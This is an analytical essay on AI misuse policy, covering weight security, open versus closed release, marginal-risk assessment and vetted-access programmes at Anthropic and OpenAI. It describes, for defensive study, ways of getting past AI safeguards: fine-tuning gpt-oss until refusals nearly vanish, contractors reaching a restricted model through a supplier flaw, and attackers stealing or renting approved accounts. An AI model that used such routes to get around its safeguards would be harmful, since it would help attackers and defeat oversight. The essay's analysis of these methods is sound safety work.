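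The remaining protection, called AI security, covers models that the public can use through a provider. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who need sensitive help, such as virologists. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause serious harm. The precedent is the DNA synthesis industry, where companies that make custom genetic material screen orders for dangerous pathogens.

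Hendrycks and colleagues expect each protection to fail sometimes, so they rely on several layers to make up for one another's weaknesses. They also think rivals could co-operate on this, since no government gains when terrorists obtain dangerous materials. The United States and Russia did so after the Soviet Union collapsed, when an American programme helped to secure poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons.

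### RAND's five security levels

How well a company protects its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match the scale of attackers that Zhang summarises. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from stolen passwords to bribery. Weights are an attractive target because a thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

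| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers and people who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals, and capable groups that have not made this target a priority |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hackers, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees and industrial spies |
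| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions in their routine operations | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5, a company would keep all weights not in production use on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

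The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates that nobody had tested against real attacks of that kind. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first set of requirements for data centres at the highest level.

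Hendrycks and colleagues ask for roughly SL3 security because they want to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who might leak weights out of conviction. They consider protection against superpowers "implausible". It could take years, and it would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They also argue that theft by a rival superpower may be far less dangerous than public release, which would give the weights to terrorists as well.

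### What developers say about their own security

In 2026 the leading developers described defences against criminals more readily than defences against states. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a standard of "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. This standard is close to SL3 in the attackers it covers. Frontier Risk criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

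OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-person approval for access to model weights, staff screening and outside audits. It does not place the company on RAND's scale, so readers cannot tell which attackers OpenAI expects these measures to stop.

Anthropic is more explicit about its limits. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, the company says its defences are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack through previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no leading developer, itself included, could stop those attackers. Yet *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, notes that the company's policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry. The gap between current defences and that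 recommendation matters because some authoritarian governments have the skill to steal weights that a criminal gang could not.

Safeguards on hosted models have also failed through ordinary mistakes. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to rud.is, Anthropic let about 50,000 contractors use its models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The contractors had some 133 million exchanges with the models, and a later review of stored conversations found no sign of worrying misuse. Separately, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used a flaw in a supplier's platform to reach models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but did not obtain any weights.

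The filter failure is a problem for the idea of layered defence. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so one error removed two layers. Layers make up for one another only if they fail independently, which they may not do when a company runs all of them on the same software.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Inspectors can discover a theft of uranium by measuring what is left, but copying an AI model's weights leaves the original unchanged. The thief can also make a thousand more copies of the weights at almost no cost, whereas someone who steals enough uranium for one bomb can make only one bomb. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts the nuclear comparison for the scale of the danger but rejects it for the speed of spread, because fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure.

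RAND estimated that the weights of the largest models filled terabytes of storage, which makes a theft easier to notice or prevent. Anthropic's controls include a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. But such controls protect only the copies a company still holds, and RAND notes that securing particular copies is pointless once a model is public.

The objection about copying only partly applies to Hendrycks and colleagues, because they compare uranium with chips, not with weights. Chips cannot be copied, and inspectors can count them. However, a chip shortage mainly prevents a group from training its own model. Running an existing model takes far less computing power, so chip controls offer little protection against a small group that has already downloaded a dangerous one. Know-how can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse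 of a screen can reveal some research ideas, and that their loss could in some cases make dangerous capabilities easier to build.

Pathogens are a better comparison for model weights, since a single sample can multiply and nobody can recall it once it spreads. The parallel is closer for some uses of AI than for others, though. OpenAI points out that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and specialised equipment as well as knowledge. Someone who gets biological advice from a model also needs a laboratory and materials, so other controls could still stop them. A hacker may need only the model, a computer and an internet connection. The model may then be the only thing left to withhold, which strengthens the case for guarding it but also means a leak does more damage.

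Some researchers want to make model weights scarce by design. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests models that run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen copy would be useless without the right chips, and models that nobody can fine-tune to gain new dangerous abilities. If such methods worked reliably, weights would be more like uranium, which is hard to obtain. The paper also raises the much more drastic option of authorities stopping developers from training dangerous models at all.

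The comparison is weakest on how much restrictions would harm legitimate users. Few people have a legitimate use for weapons-grade uranium or a deadly virus, so governments can restrict both without much loss to anyone else. A general AI model that could help an attacker also helps doctors, programmers and students. Restricting the whole model would deprive all of them to stop a very small number of attackers.

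### Controlling a few capabilities, and buying time

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they do not want to restrict AI in general. They accept that open weights bring clear benefits, including for safety research, and ask developers to weigh these against the risks before each release. They are concerned about models that could help make weapons of mass destruction or carry out very sophisticated cyberattacks. Even these capabilities would remain available to people with a proven need, such as virologists who study pathogens.

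Anthropic takes a similar position in its July 2026 statement. It calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and proposes mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to determine which ones need restrictions. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it would gain if governments restricted open competitors. It acknowledges that critics have accused it of this motive, though its opposition to a ban makes the accusation less convincing. It also admits that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

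This reply is stronger for virology than for hacking, because far more people have a legitimate need to find flaws in code. The rule about attackers and defenders doesn't solve the problem either, because its result depends on the target, and a developer cannot release a hacking skill for some targets and not others. The same skill can find a flaw in Chrome, which Google can fix quickly, and one in a water plant, which the operator may take years to fix.

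Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution". They defend it as a way to give governments time to make infrastructure more resilient and stockpile protective equipment. This weakens the objection that weights will leak eventually, since a control that fails after some years may still have prevented attacks and allowed defences to improve. But how much a delay helps depends on the threat. A few months may be enough for a software company to repair its most serious flaws. Anthropic expects defence against an engineered pandemic virus to take years even in the best case, so a delay of a few months would protect people from one much less.

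## The case for open release and for regulating harmful uses instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect dangerous capabilities to leak, but they conclude that governments should work on defences instead of guarding models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they want policymakers to reject non-proliferation and aim for resilience, meaning a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working.

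They think non-proliferation will fail because many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost of training one keeps falling. To keep the same abilities out of reach, a government would need harsher controls every year. If a model leaked anyway, a country that had relied on secrecy would have few other defences. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to guard chips like uranium, would reply that advanced chips are still scarce. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that export controls on chips are a modest and defensible measure but do little to stop people using models that anyone can download.

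### Why a model cannot recognise misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers cannot make a general-purpose model safe by training it to refuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. Their example is a gang that wants to trick a company's employee into giving away a password. The gang might ask a model to summarise public posts, pick out people who work at the company and write a friendly email. A marketing team could send the same requests, and only the gang knows how it will combine the answers. The developer therefore cannot block the gang's requests without also blocking legitimate users who ask for the same things.

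A developer could give the model more information, such as browsing history, to help it judge the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks a basic rule of computer security, which is to give a program only the data it needs. It would also create a new store of private data to steal.

The argument works better for phishing than for chemical weapons, where innocent requests are rare. The provider of a hosted model can also compare an account's requests over several weeks instead of judging each one alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that closed models may be easier to monitor and that refusals slow down casual attackers, but they deny that refusals can be the main defence.

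### Who gains from open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the features that make open models risky also make them useful. A hospital, for example, can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can examine the weights directly and repeat an experiment years later, which they often cannot do with hosted models because providers retire them. Weights alone do not reveal the training data, however, so some research remains impossible.

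Defenders of computer systems may also benefit from open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It adds that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran the same software that one flaw exposed them all.

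Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the letter, and many signatories sell chips, computing power or services that people use to run open models. Their opponents also have commercial interests. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies with closed models would benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks feared rules that would entrench the largest companies. OpenAI then signed the letter too.

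The argument that open release helps poorer countries rests mostly on cost. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing power to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Few universities in poor countries could pay that, but many could download the trained models and adapt them to a local language. They would still need computers to run the models, and open weights do not reduce the power of the few companies that make advanced chips.

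### Controls at the point of harm

Supporters of open release want controls on what an attacker needs, or at the place where the damage would happen. These controls work the same way whether the attacker uses no AI, a foreign model or stolen weights.

Companies that make custom DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and check who the customer is, before shipping it. Kapoor and Narayanan would improve this screening, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that text from a model does not remove the practical obstacles to making a weapon. But screening shares a weakness with safeguards on models, because an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen.

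Banks can apply the same idea to fraud. If a cloned voice persuades a pensioner to send her savings to a stranger, her bank can hold the unusual payment and ring her to confirm it. The bank does not need to know whether the scam call came from a person or a machine. But these checks cannot help someone targeted with faked images meant to humiliate her.

In software, the main control is to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments did not respond to the first internet worms by restricting computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically, released fixes faster and paid outsiders who reported flaws. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years. Defenders now use them routinely, and have better access to their own systems than attackers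 do.

The two authors acknowledge that this did not go smoothly. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they allow that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They also admit that governments have a poor record of paying for resilience, which requires many separate bodies to act, while a restriction needs only an order to a few companies. This is a serious practical weakness in their position, because a developer can release a model in an afternoon and a hospital may not repair its software for years.

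Controls at the point of harm also need an honest authority to apply them. They offer little protection to a dissident whose attacker is the government that runs the police and courts.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Even someone who prefers these controls has to decide whether a particular release would make things worse. Kapoor and colleagues propose judging it by marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible. They break the assessment into six steps:

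1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. The first was the automated search for software flaws, where the attackers range from lone hackers to states. Attackers already had free tools, while defenders had layers of security and rewards for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with an open model, and they expected defenders to benefit from the same models. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep investing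 and would have better access to the best tools. Anyone repeating the analysis now would have to redo the fourth step, because Bengio and colleagues have found strong evidence that criminals use AI in cyberattacks.

For the second case, sexual images of real people made without their consent, Kapoor and colleagues instead found considerable marginal risk. People had faked such images with photo-editing software for years, but open image models let unskilled users make them of a specific person, often on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. Websites can remove the images, but copies in private channels remain. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to restrict the models, and favoured action against versions tailored for this abuse and against people who share the images.

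They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps of the framework incomplete. Those six may still be right, but on their own they do not show that open models increase the danger. The framework itself does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it cannot assess a threat that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI applied this kind of reasoning before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Testing only the released version of a model shows little about what a determined attacker could turn it into, so in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an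 existing model but not build one from scratch.

The OpenAI team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3 Thinking).

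| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed o3 | One point higher on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest; about equal on outside tests | Lower on every test |
| Other open models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No measured comparison |

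The hacking version failed every exercise in a simulated computer network unless the researchers gave it hints. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would risk discovery on a live system.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology and that the marginal risk was small.

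The study is unusually thorough for a company's assessment of its own product. One of its findings supports the view that developers cannot make a model safe when they build it. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biological material from the training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without the same reduction.

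But the study covers only part of the six steps. Its only measure of risk is how well the model scores on tests of ability, so it provides little evidence about existing defences or how easily people could strengthen them. Most of the biology tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The team had limited training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. The team also did not retrain the rival open models, which probably exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. For the closed model, the team used o3, although OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

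The reassuring result may not apply to the open models of 2026. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models. It cites an official British estimate from July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. That would put them level with the best closed models of about December 2025 to March 2026, all much newer than o3. In 2025, the hacking version failed mostly because it managed time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early, not because it lacked knowledge of security. Any general improvement in AI agents would therefore make such a model better at hacking, even if its developer never trained it for that.

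### US policy since 2024

Marginal risk also shaped official thinking. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to study open weights. In July, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the open models then available. It also recommended that officials collect evidence, set thresholds for specific risks and consider restrictions if a model crossed them. NTIA's *Open Model Weights Report* acknowledged that it offered little insight into future models, and that the evidence for restricting a capability might appear only after a developer had released a model that has it.

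President Trump's administration has also left open weights largely alone. On 3 June 2026 he ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the version officials showed companies in August is voluntary, covers only closed models, and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) observed that this leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open ones from China. Officials told companies they might extend the framework to open models (Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to protect access to open models (Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

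Exempting open-weight models from the US government's AI risk review is hard to justify on safety grounds. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* agrees that banning these models would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. The case for openness does not require an exemption, since developers have to test for marginal risk.

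### A trade between openness and security

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer try to combine regular open releases with testing in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026). They start by noting that developers who want an open model increasingly choose a Chinese one. Chinese models are cheap, but independent tests found them much easier to jailbreak than American ones. American companies release open models only occasionally, so developers can't plan around them.

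The leading American developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can work together against threats such as the theft and distillation (copying through a model's outputs) of their systems. The safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits over co-operation between competitors. One proposal would require any company that used it to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

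The proposal gives closed developers a reason to publish, which appeals to public spirit have not reliably done. It also goes partway towards non-proliferation, because a model that failed its evaluation would stay closed. Much would depend on who set the pass mark, since a lenient evaluator would approve almost anything and a strict one could let companies keep the legal protection while releasing very little.

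### When small steps add up

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and experts consider 70 the threshold for serious danger. If each new release scores three points higher than the last, the tenth reaches 70, yet all ten developers could truthfully report that their own model added little. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk.

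One reply is to keep the point of comparison fixed. Kapoor and colleagues allow assessors to compare a release with baselines other than the present, so an assessor could compare all ten models with the earlier one that scored 40 and see the full 30-point rise. NTIA's proposed thresholds would serve the same purpose because they depend on the level of risk, not the size of the latest increase.

Another reply is that defences improve between releases. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to watch the balance between attackers and defenders in each field, not just the attackers' abilities. If models improve in ten small steps over several years, a software company has time to fix the flaws in its software after each one. Gradual improvement helps less in biology, where defences take much longer to build.

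Fixed thresholds answer the objection best, but adopting them means accepting that some models should stay closed. Since nobody can recall published weights, the threshold would also have to be set well below the level at which models become dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts this and would let developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can control its risks. Even so, the Wilson Center points out that foreign open models will stay available whatever the United States asks of its own developers. If only American companies observed the threshold, developers elsewhere would still release models above it.

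## The case for giving vetted users access first, to gain time for defence

A third group of researchers agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that dangerous capabilities will spread, but thinks delaying that spread is still worthwhile. They want developers to offer a new capability first to vetted users, meaning people and organisations whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, and then to widen access in stages. Governments and companies would use the delay to strengthen whatever attackers could soon exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI both began releasing their strongest hacking models this way in 2026, so there is now some evidence of how the approach works.

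### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer can treat AI software as a tool, rather than as information to publish or keep secret. People can then use the software without having full access to it, much as bank customers use a cash machine without getting into the vault. Under structured access, the developer restricts what users can do with a system and prevents them from altering it to remove the restrictions. Shevlane therefore preferred cloud services to software that runs on the user's own hardware.

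Developers who use structured access must decide which capabilities to restrict. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe misuse as a series of steps in which an attacker acquires the means, uses them and causes harm, and society then responds. They generally prefer to act at the later steps, when more is known about what someone is doing, just as police mostly act after a crime. They would restrict a capability when later measures are too weak, the possible harm is great, and the restriction can target misuse without affecting much else.

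Anderljung and Hazell suggest different policies for different kinds of misuse. Software that predicts whether a molecule is toxic helps drug designers but could also help a poisoner, and little can protect people once a chemical attack begins. For such software, they suggest hosting it, blocking the most toxic results, and letting approved researchers apply to see them. For phishing emails, which are hard to tell from marketing, they suggest that the provider log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them.

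### One filter and a million users

Nearly every restriction also blocks some good uses. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of good uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a good use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of good uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a good use)

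If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefits.

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious. A filter catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so it stops 99 attackers and 9,999 honest users. Although the filter is right 99% of the time, it blocks 101 honest users for every attacker because honest users vastly outnumber attackers. If a block stops everything a user would have done, the filter is worth having only when the average attacker would do more than 101 times as much harm as the average honest user would do good. Help with a pandemic virus easily meets that condition, but help with a phishing email may not.

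Verification improves the result by letting honest users regain access. Suppose all blocked users apply for vetted access, and the provider approves 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers.

| | Filter alone | Filter and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped | 99 | 94 |
| Attackers with access | 1 | 6 |
| Honest users blocked | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
| Honest users blocked per attacker stopped | 101 | About 11 |

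Verification lets in five more attackers but restores access to about 9,000 honest people. The provider can also monitor those 9,000 far more closely than it could monitor a million users.

The approval rates are invented, and real ones could be worse. Attackers have a strong motive to fake their credentials, while many honest users will not bother to apply. In the example, each attacker also applies only once. An attacker with a 1% chance of getting past the filter would have nearly a 10% chance over ten independent attempts under new names. Identity checks help here too, because they make it harder to get each new name.

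### Adaptation buffers

Vetting can control who uses a hosted model, but it cannot stop another developer from building a similar one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controlling the spread of a capability beyond its first developer gets harder over time, so society also has to adapt. It describes adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. Planners use similar cycles for climate change, but AI changes faster, and it can be harder to trace how its use leads to harm.

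In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the time for defence is limited because the cost of matching any given level of AI ability falls quickly, even as the best model of the day costs more to train each year. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done a couple of years later on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

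A government can therefore track the most advanced AI by concentrating on a few huge data centres, but stopping novices from getting help with a bioweapon is harder, because that level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

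Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Governments can lengthen it by delaying open release, or make better use of it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner suggests that they use the buffer to help operators of power and water systems improve their security, and to get new defensive tools into wide use before attackers have equivalent models. Toner's suggestions for protecting against disease include screening orders for genetic material, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines quickly.

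Toner presents giving vetted users access first as an alternative to the policy of Hendrycks and colleagues. She reads them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, but they concede that non-proliferation is not permanent, so they disagree less than her title suggests. Toner also supports some delay, but she doubts that controls built into chips would stop terrorists, who will need less and less computing power.

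She admits that the plan may fail. Several dangerous capabilities could arrive within a few years, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. In the second case there would be almost no buffer, because the weights would already be public.

### Project Glasswing's first seven months

In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The partners in this scheme, Project Glasswing, used the model to search their own code for flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and warned that these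 companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. By that estimate, the partners' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

The partners found flaws quickly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic considers this an undercount because only some of the partners answered its survey.

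Repairs have been much slower. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a more critical analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity counted 5,276 valid and distinct flaws in Anthropic's public register, with only 217 (about 4%) listed as fixed by early November. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the register and marked 15 as fixed.

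The register may miss repairs that partners made privately to their own software, so the 4% may not apply to the whole project. But it suggests a shortage of people to check and repair flaws. By 8 October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 of them by hand. It sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to programmers who maintain open-source software and had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not security flaws.

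The early results therefore support only part of the case for vetted access. Defenders got a head start, but they spent much of it finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Attackers can still exploit the unfixed flaws when they get a similar model.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic widened its Cyber Verification Program and began moving Glasswing's members into it. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's public models block most cyber work because it is dual-use. Anyone can still use those models to review code or repair known flaws. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for more sensitive work.

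| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws | None |
| Red Team Access | Organisations with staff who test security by attacking systems with permission | Authorised test attacks and the development of tools for them | 75 |
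| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure and research on the most severe techniques | 25 |

Individuals must show government photo identification, and organisations must give their registration details. Red Team applicants also provide evidence of their work, such as a professional accreditation, and confirm that they run background checks on staff. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access with the US government. It also keeps records of what approved users do to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

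Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Approval for cyber work does not relax the safeguards on biology.

The Hacker News reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks to see how much each access tier unlocks. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Once Anthropic approves a Red Team user, it therefore relies mainly on the quality of its vetting and monitoring for this kind of work.

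Anthropic also considers risks from governments. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an applicant, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police. These rules could keep the models from some repressive governments, but they leave a private company and, for the top tier, the US government to decide whom to trust.

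### OpenAI's tiers for hacking and biology

From the start, OpenAI opened its programme to more people than Anthropic did. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was adding tiers that gave more powerful tools to users who passed stricter checks, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

In August, OpenAI introduced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Red adds models trained for authorised security testing. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, from the trade publication it-daily, reports that in a test with sensitive requests, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, the Blue version about 2%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model,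 57.3%. Like Anthropic's Defense Access, Blue gave access to very little of the most sensitive work.

In November OpenAI added a newer model to the programme. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits the researchers set. This training should reduce accidental damage during an authorised test, but it offers less protection against a user who lies about having permission.

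OpenAI also vets users in biology. Under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations that want to use its main models for biology research must describe themselves and their planned work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) states that eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September to use GPT-Rosalind, a separate model specialising in the life sciences.

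OpenAI has tried to direct some of this early access towards defence. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes a programme that sponsors vetted developers to build pandemic-preparedness tools with GPT-Rosalind. The programme is close to what Toner recommended, and it is in the field where defences take longest to build.

### Wrongful blocks and known abuse

Approved users are still sometimes blocked. Anthropic warns them that its safeguards may stop permitted work, and OpenAI has a help page for approved users who receive unexpected safety messages. Anthropic's rules do not give an error rate, so outsiders cannot replace the invented figures in the million-user example with real ones.

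The public evidence of abuse comes largely from AI companies. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel discusses Anthropic's September threat report, which describes several cases of researchers trying to use its models for potentially harmful biological work. Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity in each case. Stiefel finds this encouraging, but a company can report only the misuse it detects. The cases also suggest a weakness in vetting, since a researcher with harmful aims may have the qualifications that a provider looks for.

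Access can also leak without anyone deceiving the people who check applications, as it did when contractors reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's platform.

### Small firms, stolen accounts and bypassed safeguards

Vetting tends to favour large organisations, which already have the documents that a provider asks for. An in-house team applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can submit a security certificate or the cybersecurity section of its company's annual report. Smaller testing firms can offer other evidence, such as two certified testers and a recent client reference, but individuals can get at most Defense Access. This excludes even highly skilled independent researchers who need to develop test attacks.

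Both companies have responded by offering credits that can be spent only on their own services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million for groups that secure open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion. The credits address the complaint about cost, but they do not give a maintainer like Stenberg more time to read reports.

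An attacker could also steal an approved account or rent one from its owner. Providers have made theft harder. SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals who use OpenAI's most permissive cyber models must turn on extra account security, though organisations can instead confirm that their logins resist phishing. Anthropic will apply a similar rule to all its tiers from 15 December. These measures do little against an owner who lets someone else use the account. The provider then has to notice a change in how the account is used, which is difficult when its normal work already looks like hacking.

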